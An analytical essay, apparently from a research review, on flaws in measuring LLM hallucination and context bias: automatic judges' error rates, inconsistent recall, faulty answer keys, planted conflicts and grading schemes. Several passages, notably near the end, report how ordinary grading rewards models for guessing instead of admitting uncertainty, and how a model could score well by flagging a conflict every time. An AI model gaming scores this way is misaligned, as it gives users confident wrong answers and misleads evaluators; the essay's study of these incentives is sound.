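SAFE, an older method that many studies still use, splits an answer into single claims, writes up to five search queries for each, and checks whether the results support the claim. It uses only the snippets on the results page, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues' judge opens the pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages (about 1,500 words), and stops searching when it has enough evidence.

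I would expect full text to help, but the sample is too small to settle by how much. The six-point gap between this judge and SAFE amounts to about seven claims. The

 students also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of claims, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

Even a fairly good judge can distort the results. If r is the true share of faulty claims, s the share of faulty claims the judge catches and f the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

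$$m = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

A judge that is right 88% of the time on both true and false claims has s = 0.88 and f = 0.12. It would measure a true error rate of 60% as 57.6% and one of 30% as 34.8%, so it would slightly understate the halving. It would measure a true error rate of 1% as 12.8%, and nearly all the claims it flagged as false would be true.

Under the formula, a study can measure a rate as low as 1% only if f is about 1% or less, so its judge must raise few false alarms. But the judge may still miss many errors. If it catches only half of them, the true rate could be twice the reported one.

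OpenAI compared the grader it used for ChatGPT-style prompts with people, and the two agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people had. That is plausible, since a person with limited time can easily miss a wrong date. But OpenAI doesn't report how often each was right when they disagreed, and it was judging its own grader.

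The 75% agreement also can't apply to ordinary claims from an accurate model. A quarter of the verdicts differed, so if the grader flagged more claims than the people did, it must have flagged at least an eighth of the sample. The sample probably contained an unusual number of doubtful claims, or came from models that made many errors.

### Judges with memories of their own

A language model used as a judge has also learned facts in training, some of them false or outdated. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well 14 models detect errors planted in encyclopedia passages and in answers to factual questions. Half of the texts contained an error. A model got half a point for answering "uncertain", so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%.

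On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9%, GPT-5.4 71.3% and Qwen3-8B 53.8%. Most models were much worse at finding the exact words that were wrong. Models that hallucinated less in their own writing tended to locate errors more accurately, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same knowledge.

Across five Qwen3 models, web search improved all three skills on average, generally by more than extra reasoning did. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could trail the best models without it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the limit to incomplete or irrelevant search results and to weak models' difficulty in using them, which are also problems for the system being judged.

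If a judge model without search learned the same outdated fact as the model it grades, it will probably mark the outdated answer correct. Search should help, but only if the judge relies on the retrieved page rather than on what it learned in training.

Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't entirely avoid this. If the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, the judge faces the same conflict between context and memory that the experiment tests. The tests with real documents suggest that a capable model would usually follow the reference. But in tests with deliberately false documents, the reference is also false, and a judge might not mark "wood is magnetic" as correct. Multiple choice and exact matching avoid this problem, but they mark some correct wordings wrong.

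Detecting hallucinations may be even harder with long documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues write in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that benchmarks for detectors severely lack retrieval cases with long contexts, partly because their length makes them hard for people to label. A human check on an automatic judge would be most useful in these same cases.

### What the model knew beforehand

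Most researchers ask the model each question once without documents and keep the questions it answers correctly. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model has firmly memorized the fact, because models often give a different answer when asked again.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, provide a measure of this, although they had another purpose. They had four models answer SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. If the same model judged its two answers inconsistent, the system replied "I don't know" instead. These figures follow from their published scores:

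| Model | Right, before → after the check | Wrong, before → after the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed most of the wrong answers for three of the models, as expected if they were guesses. It also removed between 8% and 27% of the right answers. Some of those were presumably lucky guesses, and others were facts the model could recall only sometimes.

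When a model's answers vary between runs, documents look more harmful than they are. For example, a model might always answer half of the questions correctly and answer each of the others correctly 50% of the time. If researchers keep only the questions it gets right in one closed-book test, a third of those will be questions it answers inconsistently. When they ask the kept questions again with a document that has no effect, the model will get about 17% wrong, and they would count those errors as context bias.

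Requiring three right answers in a row would cut this false loss to about 6%. A better method is to ask the selected questions again without a document, as a control, and subtract the errors. The same effect works in reverse for prior bias. Some wrong answers would have become right on a second try anyway, so researchers can credit a correct document with corrections it did not cause.

Huang et al. and Luo et al. reduced this problem by asking each question several times. Studies that asked only once deserve less weight, particularly when they report small losses.

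The test on Vietnam's provinces showed that wording, as well as chance, can affect whether a model answers correctly. Permission to decline can also affect this. Kalai and colleagues found that under the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, the model answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right. Its weights were the same in both tests. A researcher using only the first prompt would have concluded that the model didn't know the additional answers it got right under the second.

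Whether a model "knew" a fact depends partly on how reliably researchers require it to recall that fact. A high threshold seems right for this question, because a fact that a model recalls one time in three was of little use to the user before the model received the document.

### Faulty answer keys

The reference answers can be wrong too. Bang and colleagues found incorrect ones in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions used in several of the studies of false documents. They also conclude that many models have trained on its questions and that its scoring is too harsh. SimpleQA has fewer faulty questions, but they could still account for more than half of gpt-5-thinking's errors with web search.

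Errors in the answer key distort experiments on conflict more, because these experiments select the questions on which the model's answer differs from the key. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90% of questions and the key is wrong on 3%. In 1,000 questions, the model's answer will differ from the key on about 127, and the model will be right on 27 of those. About a fifth of the answers that researchers classify as wrong memories would then be correct. If the model knows 95% of the answers, the share exceeds a third.

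When the answer key is wrong, the "correct" document is false, and the study records prior bias even though the model is right to reject it. Recent models keep only a few percent of their answers marked wrong after reading a correct document, so a modest number of faulty keys could account for much of that figure. Kortukov and colleagues checked supposed errors by hand and found that many were correct answers or formatting faults, which is consistent with this explanation.

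An answer key can also go out of date after publication. A model with search may then lose points for giving the current answer, while one without search gains points for giving the old one. This biases the comparison against retrieval on the questions where it should help most. HalluLens partly avoids stale and leaked questions by generating new ones for each test. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and in October 2026 it reported an average difference of 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. This is good evidence that leaked questions had not inflated the scores, but the comparison can't reveal an error common to both sets.

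### How artificial the conflicts are

Qiu and colleagues explain that researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. But planted text may be easier to follow or to spot than what a search would return.

In one part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues altered passages from ten reading tests so that they supported a different answer. Most models scored no lower on the altered passages than on the originals, and one, Command R, scored 88% on the altered passages and 81% on the originals. A language model asked to support an answer presumably states it more plainly than most web pages do, so tests with such passages may exaggerate how readily models follow a document, whether it is true or false.

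Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of sound and altered texts, and their results suggest that the models tended to learn the pattern of the planted errors. Both models got better at finding errors in new texts made the same way. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but did worse on English text and on records of agents' actions. A remedy that trains models on swapped names could have a similar limitation, because the models might do well on its benchmark by recognizing how swapped names look.

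Qiu and colleagues report that, across 14 models, scores on planted errors correlated strongly with success at finding natural ones. Planted errors are probably adequate for ranking models, but they are much less useful for estimating how many errors a product makes, because the researchers choose how often the errors occur and how believable they are. Rankings may not carry over from one task to another, since relying on the context helped in some of the tasks in *Task Matters* and hurt in others.

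### Grading that rewards a guess

Scores can also influence what developers build. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 paper that ordinary grading rewards guessing even when a model can search, and this applies especially to conflicts. In the earlier example, where a document and the model's memory disagree, each answer has a 37.5% chance of being right. Ordinary grading therefore awards an average of 0.375 points for picking one and nothing for saying that the sources disagree.

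Partial credit doesn't necessarily fix this. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, only WildBench doesn't grade answers as simply right or wrong. Its judge rates responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily get 3 or 4.

The 2026 paper tests the incentive directly. Under ordinary grading, the consistency check lowered all four models' scores because it removed some right answers, and removing wrong ones earned no credit. When each error lost one point, the check raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. When Kalai and colleagues stated in the question that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, as they recommend, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than always answering "I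 don't know."

They also report that the check helped when the prompt said errors would not be penalized. But in that case they replaced the check with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers, so the lack of a drop in accuracy is unsurprising.

The experiment shows that ordinary grading penalizes a useful safeguard, but it does not show that grading is a main cause of hallucination in the models people use. In at least one case, a developer released a more cautious model despite its lower score. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers have worked, released GPT-5-mini, which scored 16.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% for the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% of the questions and o4-mini to 76.8%.

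Telling models to look for contradictions can also make them less accurate when there are none. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the documents contradicted each other, then gave them ordinary passages with no contradiction. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. A test that gives credit for reporting conflicts therefore needs some cases without one, or a model could score well by reporting a conflict every time.
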